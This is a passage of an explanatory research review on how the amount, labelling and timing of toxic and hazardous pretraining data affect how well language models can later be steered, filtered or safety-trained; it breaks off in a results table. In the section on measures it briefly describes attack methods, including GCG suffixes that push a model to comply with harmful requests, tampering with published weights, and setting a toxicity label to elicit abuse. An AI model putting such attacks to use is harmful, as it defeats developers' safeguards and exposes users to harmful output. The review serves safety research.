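# Does the timing and labelling of harmful data in pretraining affect how controllable a language model is later?

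## The question, and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on trillions of words, mostly from the web, in a long stage called pretraining. This text includes abuse, instructions for crimes and stories about machines that turn on their makers. Much shorter stages then turn the model into an assistant and try to make it polite, useful and hard to misuse. Harmful text in pretraining may affect how well these later stages work, but whether it helps or hurts is an open question. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, reports evidence that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves and sometimes reduces the safety of the finished system, and calls for more work on the relationship.

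Suppose a developer runs a classifier over a corpus and finds that a few per cent of the documents are toxic, meaning abusive, hateful or obscene. That share is realistic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored two web collections of about 8 million documents each and rated 2.1% of one and 4.3% of the other as toxic. The second collection was the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2 and had already been filtered with a blocklist of offensive forums. Both are small by current standards. In a corpus of six trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), 2% is 120 billion tokens.

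The developer can delete the toxic documents, on the theory that a model will not easily imitate what was never in its training data. Or the developer can keep them, on the theory that a model trained on almost no abuse will represent abuse poorly, which makes it hard to steer the model away from it. Labelling the documents as toxic is an attempt to get the benefits of both. The developer can also hold the toxic text back until the model has trained on cleaner material for a while. These options can be combined, for example by deleting the worst documents and labelling the rest. The developer wants to know which choice makes the finished model easiest to control.

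### How a model gets made

Pretraining works by next-token prediction. Given the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}$ of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to lower the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the model gave a probability of 0.25 to the token that came next, that token adds about 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 1, it adds nothing. The formula has no term for whether the text is harmful, so the model learns to predict insults in the same way as it learns to predict capital cities. It also learns which cues in the context make an insult likely, including labels, which the developer controls.

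Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When given a question, the model may answer or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the full training sequence, including the data, for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and midtraining used another 100 billion. The next stage used a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the models can handle, and post-training came last.

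Midtraining is the late part of base-model training, in which developers typically lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and switch to selected data such as mathematics and code. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe it as a series of phases that refine the data, adapt the learning schedule and lengthen the context. The term has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, and in their own runs specialised code entered the mix after only a tenth of the training steps. In Olmo 3, midtraining makes up less than 2% of the tokens, and its data includes sample instructions and worked reasoning, so some of what looks like post-training starts early. Readers therefore need token counts as well as stage names to tell when a model saw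 particular data.

Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good replies and continues training on them with the next-token loss, commonly counted on the replies alone. Preference training then uses comparisons between replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, each example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, and training lowers

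$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one does. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check that an answer is correct (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

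All this is small compared with pretraining. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that alignment and control happen in the final 1% of training tokens or later, when the model is used. They suggest this helps explain why such control breaks so easily, since a small correction is made to a model that has already learned a great deal from predicting text. If they are right, what a model learns in pretraining deserves more attention than it usually gets.

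### What "controllable" can mean

Controllability is how far a developer can move a trained model's behaviour in a chosen direction, how much ability the model loses as a result, and how well the change lasts. No single test measures all three, and the studies use at least six.

Prompting is the simplest way to control a model's output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to keep its output respectful and free of toxic content, and measure how much toxicity falls.

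Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A concept such as toxicity may correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers look for that direction with a linear probe. Li and colleagues take 8,960 short texts that people have marked as toxic or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations $h$ at the last token. They fit a classifier of the form $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned, on four fifths of the texts and test its accuracy on the remaining fifth. They do this separately for each of the model's many attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one token to another.

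To steer the model, Li and colleagues shift the activations of the 30 highest-ranked attention heads while it generates text. Roughly, $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ points away from toxicity and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. A larger $\alpha$ steers more strongly but can damage the text more, so they also track the prediction loss on ordinary web pages.

A probe with high accuracy shows that a concept can be read from a weighted sum of activations, but not that the model relies on the direction those weights define when it produces words. Testing that requires changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the output changes. Probe results also aren't interchangeable between studies, because studies can probe different layers and use different examples. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026)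 probes only the final layer, using web documents that another language model graded as safe or unsafe.

A third measure is how a model responds to supervised and preference training. Researchers give several base models identical post-training and compare the results. The model that does better before post-training can do worse after it, so a study that tests only base models cannot settle the question.

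Safety-aware decoding changes how the program picks its words. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scatter a special warning token through harmful documents during pretraining, so that the trained model gives this token a high probability when the text is turning harmful. Their SafeBeam procedure uses that probability, so it works only on a model that has learned the token. Ordinary beam search holds several candidate continuations, extends each by one token and keeps the most probable. SafeBeam also computes, for each extended candidate, the probability that the warning token would come next, and discards the half with the highest probabilities before keeping the most probable of the remaining candidates.

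The remaining two tests concern whether control holds. In attack tests, an adversary tries to undo it. A common method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses access to the model's internals to search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when the string is added after a harmful request. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes such prompt attacks from tampering, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. Anyone can attempt tampering once a developer has published the parameters. The second test, benign fine-tuning, involves no adversary. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, so Sam and colleagues train their finished models for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then repeat the safety tests.

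A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. SafeBeam depends on the model detecting harmful text clearly, while ordinary sampling depends on the model rarely producing it, and training that improves one may not improve the other. Because a model that refuses every request would resist every attack but be useless, Sam and colleagues also send harmless requests and use a language model to sort the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. SafeBeam needs a fifth category for replies that stop because the warning token has appeared.

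### How researchers score toxicity and attacks

Much of the research on toxic text relies on the Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 by how likely the text is to count as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Gehman and colleagues count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. Their test set contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and a model continues each opening 25 times. They report the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all openings, and the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. Both measures depend on the most toxic continuation, so a model that rarely produces toxic text can still score badly. For example, if each continuation independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, 53% of openings would have at least one toxic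 continuation. Other studies report toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100, and their figures can't be converted to these measures.

Researchers disagree about how to read the score. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability. When they checked 100 web documents by hand, they agreed with the service 88% of the time, compared with 80% for machine-written text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic. If so, the same score implies a much lower chance of toxicity in a corpus where toxicity is rare. By Bayes' rule, a text that scores 0.9 on the half-toxic scale has only about a 22% chance of being toxic in a corpus where 3% of texts are. The developer's "few per cent" may therefore include many texts that are not toxic.

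Hartmann and colleagues also report that the service scores text without its context, uses only the first 501 characters, and has rated harmless sentences as toxic because they name a minority identity. Jigsaw also retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored the openings of Gehman and colleagues with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by a net 49%. When the same service is used both to select the documents to delete and to score the resulting model, its mistakes go unnoticed. Comparisons within one study, scored at one time, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets as the last day of service.

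The attack success rate is a simpler measure, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. It still depends on which requests the researchers chose, how words are sampled from the model, and who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Base models do not hold conversations, so Maini and colleagues rewrite harmful requests as the opening of a text and check whether the model completes it. Li and colleagues use 200 attack prompts, so if the true rate is near 40%, chance alone gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

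### Three kinds of harmful data

"Harmful" data covers several kinds of text that have little in common. Toxic text is defined by its style and attitude, so an argument about football that is full of swearing would get a high toxicity score even though it endangers nobody. Hazardous knowledge consists of facts or skills that could help someone cause serious harm, whatever the tone. A laboratory protocol for growing a pathogen would probably get a toxicity score near zero. Descriptions of misbehaving AI in fiction, news and safety research are usually neither rude nor dangerous as information, but the worry is that a model will draw on them when it later acts as an AI assistant.

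The best treatment may differ among the three kinds of data, so a result about one may not hold for the others. A polite model can understand insults thoroughly, and may need to in order to recognise them, so exposure to toxic text may help. With hazardous knowledge, the content itself is the danger. Labelling the pathogen protocol does not stop the model from learning it, and an attacker who gets past the model's refusals can obtain it, so the case for deletion looks much stronger. For text about AI, the ratio of good examples to bad ones might matter more than whether any bad ones are present.

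The experiments do not always separate abusive text from harmful know-how. Li and colleagues use posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which contain little besides toxic text. Maini and colleagues grade web pages for harm from 0 to 5, using categories that range from harassment and discrimination to malware and fraud, so their harmful text includes both kinds.

### The kinds of evidence

Theory and toy models offer the clearest view of a mechanism, but they can differ greatly from a working language model. Li and colleagues, for instance, train a four-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) with only four numbers per token in its main internal channel, on artificial sequences whose statistics they set themselves.

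The main evidence comes from controlled pretraining runs, in which researchers train several models from scratch and vary the amount of harmful text, its labels, or the point at which labelled text enters. These runs can show cause and effect, but they are expensive and therefore small. Li and colleagues train models of about 1 billion parameters on at most 25.7 billion tokens, with two runs per setting. Sam and colleagues use 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, still a tenth of the tokens used to train Olmo 3. It is also hard to change one thing at a time. Adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text increases the total amount of training. Starting safety data later reduces how much of it the model is trained on, so an apparent effect of timing could be due to the smaller amount.

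Released models have the realistic scale that these runs lack, but they have no comparison group, since no company publishes a second version of its flagship model that differs only in how toxic text was handled in training. Most developers also do not disclose their training data in any detail, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts among the main obstacles to outside study. Olmo 3's training data is public, but the model has no such comparison version.

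## Theory and toy models of why exposure or labels could help

Harmful text in pretraining could affect later control in at least three ways, and each points the developer towards a different choice.

The recognition explanation assumes that a model must train on harmful text before it can represent harm as a distinct concept, and that a developer can steer a model well only along concepts it represents distinctly. This would be a reason to keep toxic text, with or without labels. If so, adding toxic text should make linear probes for toxicity more accurate and let a developer suppress toxicity with less loss of ability, even though the base model becomes more toxic without intervention. The benefit should level off once the model has trained on enough toxic text.

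According to the separation explanation, a label lets the model learn harmful text under a condition that the developer can later switch off. This is a reason to keep the text and label it. A model trained with labels should be easier to control than one trained on the same documents without them. Most of this advantage should disappear when the label is missing or an attacker can set it.

The simplest explanation is ignorance. Nobody can make a model produce what it never learned, so developers should delete harmful data before pretraining. If this is right, a filtered model need not behave better than an unfiltered one in ordinary use, where refusals already block harmful output. It should be safer when an attack or further training breaks the refusals, but worse at recognising the kind of text that was deleted.

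These explanations could all be true at once, for different kinds of data. Recognition and ignorance share the premise that alignment training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text and leaves it in place. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings to this effect and infer that developers might as well strengthen the model's representation of toxicity, which would make toxic output easier to detect and suppress. One could equally infer from the same findings that developers should keep the mechanism from forming.

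### Recognition and crowded representations

Suppose a model has $M$ activations at some point, and each concept, or "feature", has its own direction in that $M$-dimensional space. At most $M$ directions can be at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs far more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the directions must then overlap, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others, which they call interference.

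"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a tiny network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, so having them share dimensions adds little reconstruction error.

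For steering, crowding is a nuisance. If $v$ is the toxicity direction and $w$ is the direction of some other feature, both of length 1, then adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the reading along $w$ by $\alpha\, v \cdot w$. With an overlap of 0.8, a shift of strength 10 moves the other feature by 8. Li and colleagues therefore define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature,

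$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

which is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. It runs from 0, for a feature at right angles to all others, to 1.

The absolute value makes this a strict measure. Every feature in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues has an entanglement of 0.81, and each feature in an opposite pair has an entanglement of 1, yet the network reconstructs such features well because a nonlinear step can discard negative interference. The strictness is still reasonable here, because a developer who pushes the activations away from one feature also pushes them towards its opposite, regardless of what the network can filter out when reconstructing features.

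### How much overlap geometry forces

When there are more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable, and a classical result called the Welch bound gives the minimum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for this. It starts with $N$ unit vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_N$ in $M$ dimensions, where $N > M$, and the $N \times N$ table $G$ of their dot products $v_i \cdot v_j$.

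The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of $G$ add up to $N$. Because the directions lie in $M$ dimensions, at most $M$ eigenvalues differ from zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $M$ numbers that add up to $N$ have squares that add up to at least $N^2/M$. The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the squares of all entries in the table. Subtracting the $N$ diagonal ones leaves

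$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N^2}{M} - N \;=\; \frac{N(N-M)}{M}.$$

There are $N(N-1)$ terms on the left, and the largest is at least as big as the average, so

$$\max_{i \neq j} |v_i \cdot v_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

For 12 features in 4 dimensions this is $\sqrt{8/44}$, or about 0.43. No arrangement reaches that figure, although Li and colleagues take it as the lowest possible average entanglement in their toy model. The best arrangement of 12 lines in 4 dimensions leaves the closest pairs 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, according to the packing bounds and tables in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*.

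### The Markov-chain experiment

Li and colleagues built a small artificial language to test whether data can reduce entanglement. Three cyclic Markov chains generate it, each stepping through the same four symbols in its own order. One might run A, B, C, D and back to A, while another runs A, C, B, D, so predicting the next symbol requires identifying the chain. Each chain yields four distinct sequences, and each sequence counts as one feature, for a total of 12. The model is a 4-layer transformer whose residual stream, the main channel between layers, has 4 dimensions.

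One chain contributes less data than the other two, and Li and colleagues varied how much less. For each mixture, they trained the model ten times from different random starting points, then used linear probes to find each feature's direction. When the rare chain's share of the data was smallest, its features were more entangled than the rest. As that share grew, their entanglement fell until it was close to that of the common features.

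That is the direction the recognition explanation predicts, and this reasoning led Li and colleagues to train 1-billion-parameter models on toxic text. Oddly, though, the common features in the toy model had all the data they needed but still settled at an entanglement of about 0.8, well above 0.5. The distribution of angles implies an average of about 0.84 for twelve random directions in 4 dimensions, so the well-trained features were hardly better spread out than random ones. Perhaps training did not economise on space in the way the theory describes, or perhaps the probes, whose weights Li and colleagues averaged over the vocabulary, locate the features only roughly. Either way, the experiment shows rare features catching up with common ones, but not any feature becoming cleanly separate.

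### How far four dimensions can speak for a thousand

Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own toy networks that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Width is the most obvious difference. Li and colleagues report a width of 1,024 for their 1-billion-parameter model. If such a model held a million features, the Welch bound would be about 0.03. Evenly spread directions would then be almost at right angles, and a shift of strength 10 would move the nearest other feature by 0.3 instead of 8.

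Small overlaps can still add up. Shi and colleagues note that if $k$ features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, the interference on any reading can reach $k$ times the largest overlap. Thirty active features with an overlap of 0.03 could produce interference of 0.9 in the worst case, nearly as large as a full-strength signal. The entanglement measure includes only the closest neighbour, which makes it a sensible summary in 4 dimensions but a much poorer one in 1,024.

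A wide model may also spread its features unevenly, which gives recognition better theoretical support. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks on up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. When the networks represented all of the features, the frequent ones were nearly at right angles to each other, with overlaps close to the Welch bound, and the rare ones overlapped more. The number of well-separated features was roughly $M^2/2$. They then examined four families of released language models, treating each token as a feature. In the matrix that turns activations into token predictions, the average squared overlap shrank roughly in proportion to $1/M$, as in the toy networks. So some of the geometry carries over to language models, at least for tokens. But toxicity is not a token, and nobody has a list of a language model's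 features that would show how toxicity ranks among them by frequency.

The Markov chains also leave out correlation, because every sequence comes from a single chain and so no two features ever occur together. On the web, toxicity often appears alongside anger, slang and certain political arguments. Shi and colleagues report that features that often occur together may end up in similar directions because the overlap helps the network reconstruct them. An entangled toxicity direction might therefore reflect a real pattern in the data rather than a lack of space. If so, more posts from the same forum could tie toxicity even more closely to that forum's style. More varied examples, such as polite cruelty and friendly swearing, would separate toxicity from style.

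### Frequency and linear representations in real models

A linear probe must be able to read a concept before a developer can steer along the direction the probe finds. There is some evidence that probes are more likely to be able to read frequent concepts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a network with 800 dimensions trained on real word data. At the chosen threshold, a linear test recovered the 522 most frequent words but not the other 4,073.

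*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of full-sized language models. They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one that links a country to its capital, in OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map (plus a constant) from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. They then tested the map by intervening on the model, which is a stronger test than a probe. For example, given "Miles Davis plays the", they edited the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would predict "guitar" instead of "trumpet". A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that worked.

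In the OLMo models, the score correlated strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data ($r = 0.82$). It passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. These results suggest that larger models need less exposure, but three models are too few to establish this.

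Merullo and colleagues also examined eight checkpoints of the OLMo models, saved between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens into training. The stage of training made no visible difference. A relation whose pairs had already appeared often enough usually had a good linear map even at the earliest checkpoint. This suggests that a model needs a certain amount of exposure and that the timing of the exposure matters little. But Merullo and colleagues only counted what was in the data and did not change it, so other properties of frequent facts could explain part of the correlation.

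These thresholds apply only loosely to toxicity. They concern specific pairs of names, and Merullo and colleagues deliberately left out relations that are not factual, while "toxic" covers many kinds of text, some of them subtle and uncommon. If 2% of a six-trillion-token corpus is toxic and a document averages 1,000 tokens, the corpus contains 120 million toxic documents. A filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 1.2 million, far above any threshold in the study. Taken literally, this would mean that ordinary filtering never makes toxicity rare enough to matter. Even as a loose comparison, it gives a reason to expect adding toxic text to help most where the starting corpus is small or unusually clean, and less in a very large corpus that already contains plenty.

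### Separation and the mixture argument

The case for labels rests on probability and needs no geometry. In the paper on their MANCELLE models, Castillo and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a corpus that mixes two types of text, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels must infer the type from the preceding tokens. Let $q_f$ be the probability it gives to type $f$ after reading them, and $r_f(w)$ the probability that a text of type $f$ would continue with the word $w$. The model's prediction is then a weighted average over the types:

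$$P(w) = \sum_f q_f\, r_f(w).$$

The weights $q_f$ depend on the text so far, so whoever writes the prompt controls them.

Let the two types be toxic and clean, with toxic text making up 5% of the corpus, and take a prompt that is 20 times likelier in toxic text than in clean text. By Bayes' rule the probability of the toxic type rises from 5% to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 20}{0.05 \times 20 + 0.95} \approx 0.51.$$

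Suppose the next word is an insult 30% of the time in toxic documents and 0.1% of the time in clean ones. If the prompt so far is equally likely to come from either type, the model should give an insult a probability of about 15%. If the prompt continues with a second sentence that is again 20 times more likely in toxic text, the probability that the document is toxic rises to 95%. The model is still predicting the corpus correctly when this happens.

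If every document starts with a label and the developer supplies "clean", the model predicts from $r_{\text{clean}}(w)$ alone. The weights no longer affect the prediction, so in this idealised example the probability of an insult stays at 0.1% however provocative the prompt is.

Real labels come from classifiers that make mistakes. Suppose the classifier misses one toxic document in ten and wrongly flags no clean ones. Among documents labelled "clean", the odds of toxic to clean are 0.005 to 0.95. One provocative sentence raises the hidden toxic share to about 10%, and two raise it to 68%. Deleting everything the same classifier flags would leave the same odds, so on this simple model the "clean" label protects against a provocative prompt only about as well as filtering does. The labelled model also learns from the flagged documents. That may help it to recognise toxic text, but it means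 that anyone who can set the label to "toxic" can ask for more of it. An attacker may be able to do this if the label is an ordinary token in the prompt.

### Why a model might ignore its label

Training lowers a model's prediction loss, so a label matters only as far as it helps with prediction. Let $C$ be the context so far, $Y$ the text that follows and $F$ the label. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model that ignores $F$ cannot bring its average loss on $Y$ below $H(Y \mid C)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the context is known. A model that uses the label can get down to $H(Y \mid C, F)$. The difference between these limits is the conditional mutual information, $I(Y; F \mid C)$, and it is the only incentive training gives for using the label. It is zero if the context already reveals everything the label would about the coming text.

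The information a label can add is limited by the remaining uncertainty about the document's type. In the running example, a document starts with a 5% chance of being toxic, which is 0.29 bits of uncertainty. This rises to almost 1 bit after the first provocative sentence, when the two types are about equally likely, and falls to 0.27 bits after the second. So the label can help the model most when the context is ambiguous, and a "toxic" label is nearly redundant once a document is plainly abusive.

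This is awkward for the developer, who wants the "clean" label to work in plainly abusive contexts. The mixture argument depends on the model having learned the right prediction for that combination, but training contains few examples of it, mostly classifier errors and documents that start badly and improve. Castillo and colleagues try to make the model rely more on the label by splicing together pieces of different documents, which makes the context a worse guide to what follows.

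Richer labels can give a model more information about the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trains a 12-layer transformer on strings from artificial grammars that have five levels, with two equally likely sets of rules at each level. The label can reveal none of the levels, one, three or all five, and the training loss covers only the strings, not the label. A full label narrows 32 possible grammars to one, which provides 5 bits of information at the start of a string. A toxic-or-clean label on a corpus with 5% toxic text provides at most 0.29 bits on average. If the mutual-information argument is right, a model should learn to rely more on labels that specify what is harmful in a document and why than on a bare toxicity flag, provided the detail helps to predict the text.

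### Ignorance and its limits

In the mixture formula, deleting every document of a type sets that type's starting probability to zero, and no prompt can raise it. Partial deletion has a much weaker effect. Removing nine tenths of the toxic text cuts its starting odds tenfold, but a single sentence in the prompt that is 20 times more likely in toxic text than in other text more than cancels the cut.

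Deletion also makes the model's predictions within the type worse. A model that has trained on a handful of virology protocols may recognise that a protocol is called for and still get the steps wrong. Ignorance should be most useful for content like this, which is specific and hard to guess from other text. It should be less useful for abuse, which uses ordinary vocabulary and grammar, so a model can assemble an insult from parts it learned elsewhere. Li and colleagues add that people often give offence without being aware of it, which suggests that a model with a poor representation of toxicity could do the same.

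A language model can learn some facts from very few mentions. Among the relations Merullo and colleagues studied was the one between stars and their constellations, whose pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average in some 2 trillion tokens. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion OLMo still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the linear edit succeeded in only 44% of cases. Facts about stars are harmless, and a short answer is easier to learn than a long procedure. If hazardous facts behave in the same way, however, a filter that leaves a few dozen mentions could produce a model that can still supply the fact but that the developer can no longer reliably suppress with a linear edit.

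## Experiments that vary how much toxic text a model sees

Before 2025, most experiments on toxic pretraining text removed some of it and then examined the base model. Models trained on less toxic text produced less abuse, but they were also somewhat worse at recognising abuse and at some unrelated tasks. Hardly anyone asked whether the models became easier or harder to control afterwards. Li and colleagues made that their main question in 2025 and studied it by adding toxic text to a clean corpus.

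### What filtering was known to cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on full and filtered versions of C4, a widely used collection of web pages. A keyword filter had already removed pages with insults and slurs from C4, and only 0.6% of the remaining documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on the Perspective API. For the filtered versions, the researchers removed every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the corpus. The model trained on the full corpus produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87% of the toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. With the strictest filter, that share fell to 41%.

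With the strictest filter, the model's loss on web text rose to roughly that of a model a third its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. A linear classifier that detected toxicity from the model's activations also got worse. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The recognition explanation predicts such a drop, but the filter also deleted more than three quarters of the documents, which alone might have weakened the representation.

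In the same study, Welbl and colleagues ran an early test of steering with PPLM, which trains a linear toxicity classifier on a model's activations and pushes the activations towards the non-toxic side during generation. PPLM lowered the share of toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 87% to 76% for the unfiltered model, and from 41% to 37% for the most heavily filtered one. For non-toxic prompts, the shares fell from 44% to 25% and from 17% to 9%. Steering reduced these shares by similar proportions in both models, and the filtered model remained much less toxic. This result counts against the idea that filtering ruins steering, but the test was narrow. The unfiltered corpus was nearly clean, so the comparison is between very little toxic text and almost none, and the two models differed in fluency before any steering.

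Filters also remove text they should keep. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised loss most on text about or by marginalised groups, including tweets in African-American English. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the model's highest-scoring outputs harmless.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with four methods applied to GPT-2 after pretraining. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). PPLM steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the labelled data behind all four methods, in which dialect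 and identity words appear with the "toxic" label far too often. A pretraining filter or steering direction built on such data would inherit the error.

The largest of the older studies is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare ways of selecting data. To study toxicity, they removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold, using five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They tested the models for toxic generation on prompts that tend to elicit abuse, and for toxicity identification after fine-tuning each model on labelled examples from standard collections of offensive text.

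The strictest filter on C4 removed 39% of the documents, which cut toxic generation by 52% and toxicity identification by 5%. A milder filter removed 24% and cut toxic generation by 35% and identification by less than 2%. Longpre and colleagues also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. It raised toxic generation by 16% and improved identification by 1.4%.

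Filtering shrinks the corpus, so a model could get worse at identifying toxic text simply because it has less training text. Another result from Longpre and colleagues makes this unlikely to be the only cause. When they filtered for quality instead, identification kept improving even after they had removed 55% of the documents. The toxic documents themselves therefore probably helped models identify toxicity. The loss in accuracy after the strictest toxicity filter varied by test. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups, accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. On the hardest test, which people had written to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. Each setting had a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

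Longpre and colleagues anticipated the later work by suggesting that developers use pretraining to build a model's ability to identify toxicity, since they already had ways to curb toxic output after pretraining. The study did not test whether those methods work better on a model pretrained on more toxic text.

### Adding 4chan to clean data

Li and colleagues trained models with the architecture of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and gave every model the same C4 text. They added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board to this text in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Every model saw the same amount of clean text, so a lack of it could not explain worse performance, as it could in the filtering studies.

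As expected, toxic data made the base models' output more toxic. At 10% toxic data, average toxicity on Perspective's scale of 0 to 100 rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on prompts from ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability across 57 subjects, hardly changed. At equal token counts, it was 31.2% with no toxic data, 32.8% at 20% and 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall. When Li and colleagues asked the models whether a text was toxic, accuracy improved steadily with the toxic share, in line with the findings of Longpre and colleagues.

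Li and colleagues compared linear probes for toxicity in the 0% and 25% models. Mean accuracy across the attention heads was about one percentage point higher in the 25% model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average gain is small, but more heads reached very high accuracy, and steering uses only the best 30. Among the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction, Li and colleagues counted about 6 toxic entries for the 0% model and 11 for the 25% model. These results fit the recognition explanation, though they compare only the two extremes and leave out the 10% model, which performed best under steering.

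Steering reversed the models' order of toxicity. Up to 10% toxic data, models trained on more 4chan text produced less toxic output when steered. Beyond 10%, steered toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models and corpora of this size.

The turn at 10% is hard to explain by recognition alone. The models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving up to 25%, so if ease of steering depended only on recognition, the 25% model should have been the easiest to steer. Perhaps, beyond some point, the model's stronger tendency to produce toxic output outweighs further gains in recognition, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

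### Comparing the models at equal loss

The table compares the clean model and the 10% model under each form of control. Loss is the average prediction loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Control | Loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 2.60 | 41.40 | 31.15 |
| Clean | Prompting | 2.62 | 32.12 | 31.00 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 2.63 | 36.30 | 24.83 |
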